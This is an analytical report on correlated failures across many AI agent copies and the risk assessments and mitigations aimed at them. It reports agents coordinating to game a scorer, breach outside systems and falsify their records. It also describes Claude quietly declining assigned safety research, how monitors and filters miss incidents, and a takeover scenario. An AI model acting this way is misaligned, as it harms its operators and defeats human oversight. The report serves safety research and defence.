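Finding vulnerabilities also suits independent work because, as Anderson notes, an agent can find a flaw in one piece of code without knowing what the others have found. He expects coordination to matter more in a real attack, where many agents can act before the defenders respond and one agent can learn from another's discovery what to look for. In the Hugging Face attack, agents used methods that others had posted, and Anderson thinks some agents would have failed without them. Several agents also ended their own runs early to carry out experiments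 for the group, which an isolated copy would have no reason to do.

Dividing up work can also hide its purpose. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group it calls GTG-1002 had used Claude for espionage. The group had Claude split the campaign into tasks that each looked harmless, and other copies of Claude then carried them out. The case shows that a monitor can judge every copy's work acceptable even when the combined work is an attack. It doesn't show that copies would organize themselves this way, because people set up the arrangement. An analyst who adds up the harm of each copy's actions would miss this danger, even with a steep harm curve.

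### Anthropic's case for a low risk

Anthropic's risk reports cover the most severe harms, in which AI systems inside a powerful organization sabotage safety research, hide flaws in code or escape human control. Anthropic's estimate of this risk rose during 2026. Its February *Risk Report* (2026) called the risk "very low but not negligible". An April report on Claude Mythos Preview still called it very low, but higher than for previous models. The August report raised it to "low".

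Anthropic distinguishes pervasive misalignment, which appears across a broad range of inputs, from context-dependent misalignment, which appears in too few for tests to find it reliably. Its February and April reports both list, as one of the company's protections, limits on how far complex plans and context-dependent misalignment can spread. The April report, *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), argues that misbehavior tied to particular contexts is unlikely to be coherent, strategic or covert, or to stay consistent across contexts. If so, a copy that goes wrong in one conversation would have no lasting plan to pass on to others. Anthropic's main remaining concern is a rare harmful action in a context that also happens to offer a good opportunity, a coincidence it expects to be rare but possible.

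The August report divides the risk into three parts: misalignment Anthropic knows about, unknown pervasive misalignment, and unknown context-dependent misalignment. For each part, it multiplies the probability of the misalignment by the harm expected if it occurs and by the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent.

That formula can accommodate joint failures, but the last factor has to give more weight to larger failures. Suppose 99 scattered incidents would each do 1 unit of harm, and safeguards stop 99% of it. One joint failure would do 1,000 units, and safeguards stop half. About 501 units of harm get through in total. Multiplying the 100 events by the average harm per event and the average share that gets through would give only about 16. This is the same mistake as multiplying average failure rates, and it is easy to make if the evidence about safeguards comes mostly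 from small incidents.

Anderson considers Anthropic's assessment of present risk broadly reasonable, but he argues that the August report underestimates very widespread failures in the places where they could do the most damage. He also expects many of its arguments to fail as models become more capable and companies train more agents to work together. The limits described in the April report protect more against coordinated plans than against simultaneous failure, since copies that share a triggering context can fail together without a lasting goal.

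The two positions differ most over whether dangerous contexts and good opportunities coincide only by chance. Mowshowitz argues that the opportunity could itself be the trigger, for example when a model is confident that it is not being tested or has a lot to gain. The coincidence that Anthropic considers rare would then happen whenever a good opportunity arose, and copies with the same opportunity would misbehave together. He would put the overall risk at medium. Neither he nor Anderson has an estimate of how common such triggers are, and Anthropic has not observed one causing a catastrophe. The two sides disagree about how much weight to give a possibility that current tests could easily miss.

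### Groups with larger aims

Hu and Mallen of Redwood Research have argued that groups of agents could raise the risk of an AI takeover indirectly. Anderson, loosely following them, argues that uncontrolled groups will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents they draw on. An agent with an ambitious goal is less likely to succeed alone, so it has more reason to recruit others. If agents in a group sometimes change their goals, the more ambitious goals will also spread more, because agents that hold them want more influence. When a company shuts groups down, those that survive will be the most persistent and best hidden.

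Greater capability could strengthen the first step. Suppose 50 of 1,000 agents have ambitious goals and always get stuck, while the other 950 have modest goals and get stuck 10% of the time. If every stuck agent looks for help, 50 of the 145 looking have ambitious goals. If better models get stuck on modest goals only 1% of the time, 50 of about 60 do. Fewer agents would look for help, but a group that formed among them would probably aim higher.

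The Hugging Face attack only partly supports this argument. The agents looked for others after getting stuck, but the group kept to the modest goal of passing a test. Anderson also points out that OpenAI erased an earlier message board without having detected it, and agents later built another. This is weak evidence that persistent groups survive, because the old messages were gone and the same tasks and trained habits could have been enough to produce a new group.

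Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the attack, is much more alarmed by it. She thinks it went more than halfway from the reward hacking known six months earlier, in which single agents edited tests or read answer files, to a full AI takeover. The investigators found large teams of agents working on projects that outlasted individual members, including ways to falsify their own records. She had expected to find a few agents that had broken out separately, or notes that agents had come across by chance.

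In Cotra's scenario, a group of agents inside an AI company sets up a hidden operation that the company doesn't control. The group recruits newer and more capable models, then compromises the systems meant to detect it. As the company hands over more of its work to AI, the group gradually takes control of how future models are built. By then, governments and armed forces might depend on those models too. In late August 2026, Cotra expected leading agents to be capable of the first step, setting up the hidden operation, within about six months. That forecast doesn't cover when a takeover would happen.

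Her "more than halfway" is a personal judgment, and there is no agreed scale for measuring it. Each later step also depends on the earlier ones succeeding without anyone stopping them. The incident supports her view most strongly because the agents coordinated at a scale she had not expected while making little effort to hide from people. They were trying to fool an automated scorer, and a group that put the same effort into fooling investigators might have been much harder to find. The incident supports her view least on goals, since no agent in the attack is known to have sought lasting control of OpenAI.

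### Are large failures easier to stop?

A common reply to all these worries is that a large joint failure would be hard to miss. The August report makes a similar argument about many kinds of internal sabotage. A misbehaving model would probably have to make many attempts, some of those would occur where Anthropic monitors its models, and the company would detect at least one and respond.

The reply is right that large failures are noticed sooner, but the number of incidents before detection may be no smaller. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic checks 25% of one important class of its internal coding agents' actions and 0.2% of some other traffic. A monitor that checks a random 0.2% of runs and recognizes every incident it sees will find the first one after 500 incidents on average. That takes about 50 days at 10 incidents a day, and about three hours on the trigger day in the earlier example.

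In a joint failure, the operator has much less time to react. While staff investigate the first alert, scattered misbehavior adds about one incident every two hours, and a joint failure adds about 167 an hour. If harm grows with the square of the daily count, the operator would have to stop the failure within about 80 minutes of its start to bring average daily harm down to the 110 units of the independent case. If stopping it took 16 hours, as long as Grok's faulty update was live in July 2025, the average would still be about 14,000 units.

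Past incidents show that people can notice the effects of a shared problem without noticing the problem itself. OpenAI replaced the software store that its agents had overloaded without discovering that they had been using it to communicate. OpenAI had deliberately switched off monitoring for the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack, so that episode is weak evidence of how quickly people would notice a shared problem in a monitored deployment.

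Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only when it reviewed old records after the events at OpenAI. The case shows that a condition capable of triggering misbehavior can reach a very large number of runs without anyone knowing. It doesn't show that 141,006 misbehaving copies would go unnoticed, because nearly all of those runs may have been harmless.

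Visible damage attracts attention. In another case from the August report, an agent started others without monitoring on a sensitive computing cluster and accidentally deleted other people's jobs. Staff noticed the deletions and shut it down. By contrast, when Claude quietly declined to invent new ways of making models misaligned for a safety experiment, Anthropic found out three days later, when someone read through the notebook. If thousands of copies each held back a little effort on research, they might cause no visible damage. Anthropic therefore excludes such diffuse underperformance from its main argument about detection, and treats irreversible harm separately.

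Even when misbehavior is visible, a monitor may make the same mistake on every incident. Anthropic runs a second filter on its alerts to remove false alarms, and Mowshowitz notes that in two cases this filter also discarded most of the genuine ones. If the filter discards genuine alerts at random, a large failure will still produce plenty of them, but if it always discards alerts of one kind, it may discard all 4,000. If there is a 10% chance that the monitoring system can't recognize a particular kind of misbehavior, the chance of detecting it is at most 90%, however many copies misbehave that way.

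## Reducing shared failures and limiting their reach

An operator can make joint failures rarer by removing triggers and closing the channels between copies, or smaller by limiting how many copies one fault can affect. Each remedy works against only some causes.

| Remedy | Cause it addresses | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Checking task batches for impossible items | A faulty batch | Tasks that break after the check |
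| Releasing changes in stages | A bad update or system prompt | A trigger that appears after the release widens |
| Separating storage and credentials | Spread | Channels outside the operator's systems |
| Alarms that count similar events across all copies | Common causes and spread | Misbehavior the monitor can't recognize |
| Limiting how many copies can act before a person reviews | Common causes and spread | Actions that nobody thought to limit |

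### Checking tasks and instructions

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside organizations that test its unreleased models for hacking ability to confirm beforehand that every challenge is solvable in principle. This takes little work when many tasks share a source. If one template with a contradictory requirement produces 500 tasks, trying a known solution on one of them will reveal the fault.

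Tasks with separate faults take more work. A task that no model has solved may be very hard rather than faulty, so removing every unsolved task from a test of ability would remove the ones that best measure progress. Tasks can also break after someone has checked them. OpenAI says unstable infrastructure and subtle configuration errors make it hard to ensure that every training problem has its intended solution.

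Screening also fails when people overrule its correct warnings. In April 2026, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments (the tasks together with their tools and grading) for about a month and flagged over 10% of the environments in use for problems such as broken tasks and shortcuts that the grading would accept. Reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer.

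Instructions need the same checks. In the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July, the prompt wrongly stated that Claude had no internet access. Anthropic thinks this may have led Claude to doubt that the systems it found were real. Anthropic now asks testers to tell a model not to use the internet, rather than that it has no access, because that instruction still applies if someone misconfigures the environment.

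### A staged release

Suppose an operator has 10,000 copies and gives an update to 1% of them first. If the update makes 40% of copies misbehave, about 40 fail instead of 4,000, provided that someone notices the fault before the release widens. If each copy does one run, a monitor that checks a random 0.2% of runs has only an 8% chance of catching any of the 40 failures. Checking 25% would almost certainly catch several. The first stage therefore needs closer monitoring than the rest of the deployment.

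A small first stage can also miss a weaker fault. If the update makes only 1% of copies misbehave, there is a 37% chance that none of the first 100 will, and the full release then causes about 100 incidents. Seeing no misbehavior in 100 independent runs rules out only rates above about 3%, or 300 failures among 10,000 copies. Starting with 1,000 copies would lower that bound to 0.3%, but a fault as strong as the original one would then affect 400 copies. Releasing in several stages, such as 100 copies, then 1,000, then all of them, catches strong faults in the first stage and weaker ones in later stages.

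This protection fails if the trigger first appears after the release has widened. Suppose the update makes copies misbehave only on the first day of a month, and the operator expands the release from 100 copies to 10,000 after a week without incidents in the middle of a month. On the first of the next month, all 10,000 copies meet the trigger together, and about 4,000 fail. If a trigger appears on one day in 500, a first stage that lasts a week has only a 1.4% chance of including it. The operator could run test copies with the date set ahead, but this finds only triggers that someone has thought of.

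Staging also fails to contain misbehavior if the first copies can write to places the other copies read from. If each misbehaving copy causes 0.9 others to misbehave on average, the 40 initial failures grow to about 400 in total before the spread stops.

### Keeping copies apart

Separate storage limits how many copies a harmful message can reach. In the earlier example, 1,200 agents sharing one store have a 70% chance of discovering a method that all of them will adopt. Dividing them into 24 groups of 50, each with its own store, doesn't change that chance, but the method will usually reach only one or two groups.

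Closing known routes isn't enough, as OpenAI's first repair before the Hugging Face attack shows. When OpenAI rebuilt its software store on 6 July, it removed shared login details from the agents' workloads and blocked the requests they had used to become administrators. But the agents still shared a store and could look for another weakness in it. Three early attempts to reach outside websites through the new store failed, but agents succeeded within two days.

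Separate credentials prevent one copy from using another's permissions and let the operator cut off a single copy without stopping the rest. They don't stop copies from using credentials they find elsewhere, such as the 14 Hugging Face access tokens that the agents found in a public dataset.

In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra calls focusing only on securing test environments a "losing battle", because agents with the same motives will be much more capable in six months. Her objection applies to agents that are trying to get out, so separating copies should remain more dependable against accidental spread, such as one copy reading another's bad advice in a notes file.

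### Counting across copies and limiting their actions

An alarm that monitors each copy separately can miss a joint failure because each copy may misbehave only once, so the operator has to count similar events across all copies. In the earlier deployment of 10,000 copies, an ordinary day has about two incidents and a trigger day about 4,000. An alarm set at ten alerts a day would almost never go off on an ordinary day. If the monitor checks 25% of runs and detects every incident in them, the alarm would go off about 14 minutes into a trigger day. If it checks only 0.2%, it would produce about eight alerts all day, so the threshold would have to be lower.

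Staff also have to act on the alarm. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a security tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, and the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging a problem. For the most severe alerts, it expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. With the 14 minutes before the alarm, the total is 74 minutes, so even a short delay in either step would exceed the roughly 80 minutes that the previous section's example allowed for stopping a joint failure.

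A limit on actions works even when the trigger appears long after release. Suppose the operator lets only 100 copies delete data before a person reviews a sample of the deletions. If a trigger makes 40% of copies delete the wrong data, about 40 do so before the review. A reviewer who checks ten of the 100 deletions has a 99% chance of finding at least one bad deletion. If only 1% are bad, the chance is 10%, so the review is much better at stopping joint failures than scattered ones.

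The limit has to cover all copies together, since allowing one deletion per copy would permit 10,000 deletions. The limit also causes delays. If every copy needs to delete something once a day, reviewing deletions in groups of 100 requires 100 reviews a day. Groups of 1,000 require only ten, but about 400 bad deletions could happen before the first review.

### Using a different model as the reviewer

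A person can't review everything, so operators often have a second model check the first one's work. A different model may repeat fewer errors than another copy would. But in the experiment with Mistral Small, the two models' failures were still strongly dependent even when the second model came from another company.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity between models on multiple-choice questions. Accurate models agree often simply because both are right. Two independent models that are each 90% accurate are both right on 81% of questions. The researchers therefore calculated

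similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

where chance agreement is what independent models with the same accuracy would show. Their measure treats two different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probability that each model assigns to each answer. A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 is the maximum.

One study sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. The more accurate models were more similar to one another. Models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty didn't seem to explain much of the trend.

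Goel and colleagues also tested nine models as judges of other models' written answers. The judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers to be correct, compared with 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama was more accurate than Qwen2.5-7B on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). The study doesn't prove that similarity causes the favoritism, but there is no obvious reason to expect a reviewer to reject a false belief it shares with a worker.

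### Why another company's name is weak evidence

Models from different companies may share much of their training text or a base model, and one may have been trained on another's answers. Buyers often can't find out whether this is the case. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 questions with four possible answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers.

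When two models both got a question wrong, they were only about 2 percentage points more likely to choose the same answer if they came from the same company, after adjusting for accuracy. In a larger set of 349 models, the difference was about 7 points. Accuracy mattered more in the first set, where agreement rose by about 5 points with each standard deviation increase in one model's accuracy. One model from Google and one from Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public statement connecting the two models.

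Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers, each using a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants received no interviews, compared with the 0.3% expected if the choices were independent. Some of the overlap in rejections is legitimate, because the models were judging the same qualifications for the same job. Still, applicants had far fewer than 20 independent chances.

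How models write may be a more useful sign of independence. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compared them using a file-compression program. If one text makes another easier to compress, the two contain similar patterns. The researchers also compressed shuffled versions of each answer to remove the effect of how often each character appeared.

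They then counted how often each pair of models gave the same wrong answer on ten sets of questions. Pairs with less similar writing patterns shared fewer errors on all ten, after adjustment for ability and for differences in meaning. The average rank correlation was −0.216, or only about 5% of the remaining variation. Differences in meaning alone didn't clearly predict fewer shared errors. Two models can therefore give answers that sound different and still have the same weaknesses.

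Shared errors fell from 0.167 in the least diverse pairs of models to 0.086 in the most diverse, which is still above chance on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. Tieman and Markou didn't test whether choosing diverse models makes a whole system safer, and their models worked without tools.

All three studies measured wrong answers, but an operator wants to know whether a reviewer will catch misbehavior. The operator can test this directly by giving the reviewer recorded cases in which the worker misbehaved. If the worker misbehaves in 0.1% of runs and the reviewer independently misses 10% of cases, misbehavior goes undetected in 0.01% of runs. If the reviewer misses 80% of this worker's cases, that figure rises to 0.08%, even if the reviewer still misses an average of 10% across other workers.

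### Safeguards that fail under the same conditions

Alignment techniques can also share weaknesses. Dung and Mai examined seven techniques and seven conditions under which a technique might fail. The conditions included models that learn early to fake good behavior, tasks where judging an answer is no easier than producing one, and training that generalizes in dangerous ways.

Learning from human ratings, learning from AI ratings, and using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one all fit easily into current training, but they share almost all of their weaknesses. In Dung and Mai's table, all three are vulnerable to the same five conditions. AI ratings and weaker supervisors are also vulnerable to collusion between models. Six of the seven techniques in the table are vulnerable to dangerous generalization.

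Even a small shared weakness can outweigh the benefit of many layers. If ten layers each fail 10% of the time and fail independently, all ten fail together one time in ten billion. But if a tenth of each layer's failures come from one condition that defeats them all, they fail together about 1% of the time. Adding more layers with the same weakness can't lower that 1%.

Dung and Mai suggest combining techniques with different weaknesses. One promising pair is debate, in which two models argue before a human judge, and representation engineering, which detects and alters concepts inside a model. Debate might expose a deceptive model that fools representation engineering, which in turn might prevent forms of misalignment that debate misses. Nobody has shown that this combination works in a leading model.

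The ratings are exploratory judgments, and a check mark in the table means only that a condition doesn't seem to threaten a technique. The table and text disagree in places. For iterated amplification, which builds a stronger model from human-supervised subtasks, the table rules out deception and collusion as weaknesses, but according to the text both could occur.

Dung and Mai cite some experimental support for the general concern: in a 2024 experiment, three standard kinds of safety training together failed to remove a backdoor. Monitoring and limits on permissions operate outside the model's weights, so they can still work when training has failed. Dung and Mai left these measures out of their analysis but consider them promising additional layers of defense.

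### The case for using one model

Using several models has drawbacks. Suppose the operator replaces 10,000 copies of one model with 2,000 copies of each of five models. Each model has its own trigger, which appears independently on one day in 500 and makes 40% of that model's copies misbehave.

| | One model | Five models |
|---|---|---|
| Failures when one trigger appears | About 4,000 | About 800 |
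| Days with a trigger | 0.2% | 1% |
| Chance of at least one trigger day in a year | 52% | 97% |
| Average incidents a day | 10 | 10 |
| Average daily harm if harm grows with the square of the count | 32,000 | 6,500 |

Using five models instead of one makes the largest failures smaller but makes days with a large failure five times as common. Five models are worse if every day with more than 50 incidents does the same harm, but better if harm grows with the square of the number of incidents. If all five share one trigger, the operator does the extra work of running five models without making the largest failures smaller.

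One model is also easier to study than several. If 3,000 independent test runs show no misbehavior, they can bound one model's misbehavior rate at 0.1%. Splitting those runs equally among five models raises the bound to 0.5% for each. Every extra model also needs its own updates and may interact badly with the others.

A single fix can apply to every copy of a model. In February 2026, Anthropic found signs of reward hacking while training Claude Mythos Preview. The model was writing notes to a "reviewer" on tasks that never mentioned one. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from an earlier version. A developer with five separately trained models would have to look for the problem in each.

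Uniform decisions can benefit some of the people they affect. Kim and colleagues cite an argument by Peng and Garg that job applicants can be better off on average when employers all use the same model, because about as many people are hired and those who receive offers have more employers to choose from.

These drawbacks are a reason to use different models mainly as reviewers and monitors, where a shared error does the most damage. The operator can keep one well-studied model for the main work and still vary the copies' storage, permissions and release times.

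### Changes after the summer of 2026

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began restricting its research systems' network access, running risky code in isolated virtual machines, and replacing or securing shared services. It also expanded monitoring of models' reasoning and began building tools to stop all evaluations of a given type at once. It plans to train models to resist messages from unverified channels.

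Anthropic temporarily paused some evaluations and higher-risk training environments. It moved risky internal tests to more isolated environments and built a monitor that blocks attempts to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. It also extended monitoring to most internal use of its leading agents.

OpenAI's evidence that its changes work comes from its own tests. It says its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. A separate system that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each run OpenAI tested. In preliminary experiments, using the instructions and software from OpenAI's coding product could cut the rate at which models compromised outside systems by more than 99%. The effects are large, but OpenAI developed or selected the tests after learning what had happened. Shared instructions also create a new common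 cause of failure, because one bad edit could remove the protection from every copy.

Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that rewarded cheating or could easily do so. In simulations, that model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave as much. The experiment supports removing flawed environments, but it doesn't show that Anthropic's screening finds enough of them.

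Anthropic also checked transcripts from recent internal evaluations. In those that used its sandbox software, it found no case of a model breaking through to forbidden outside systems, though models had exploited some configuration errors. In a later assessment, Anthropic said that reliably finding the most worrying behaviors before release "remains challenging".

A few months without a shared failure would add little evidence, since a trigger that appears on one day in 500 has an 83% chance of not appearing for three months even if the operator changes nothing. The operator could learn more by planting a harmless fault in some copies without warning the monitoring staff, then measuring how far it spreads and how long the staff take to stop it.
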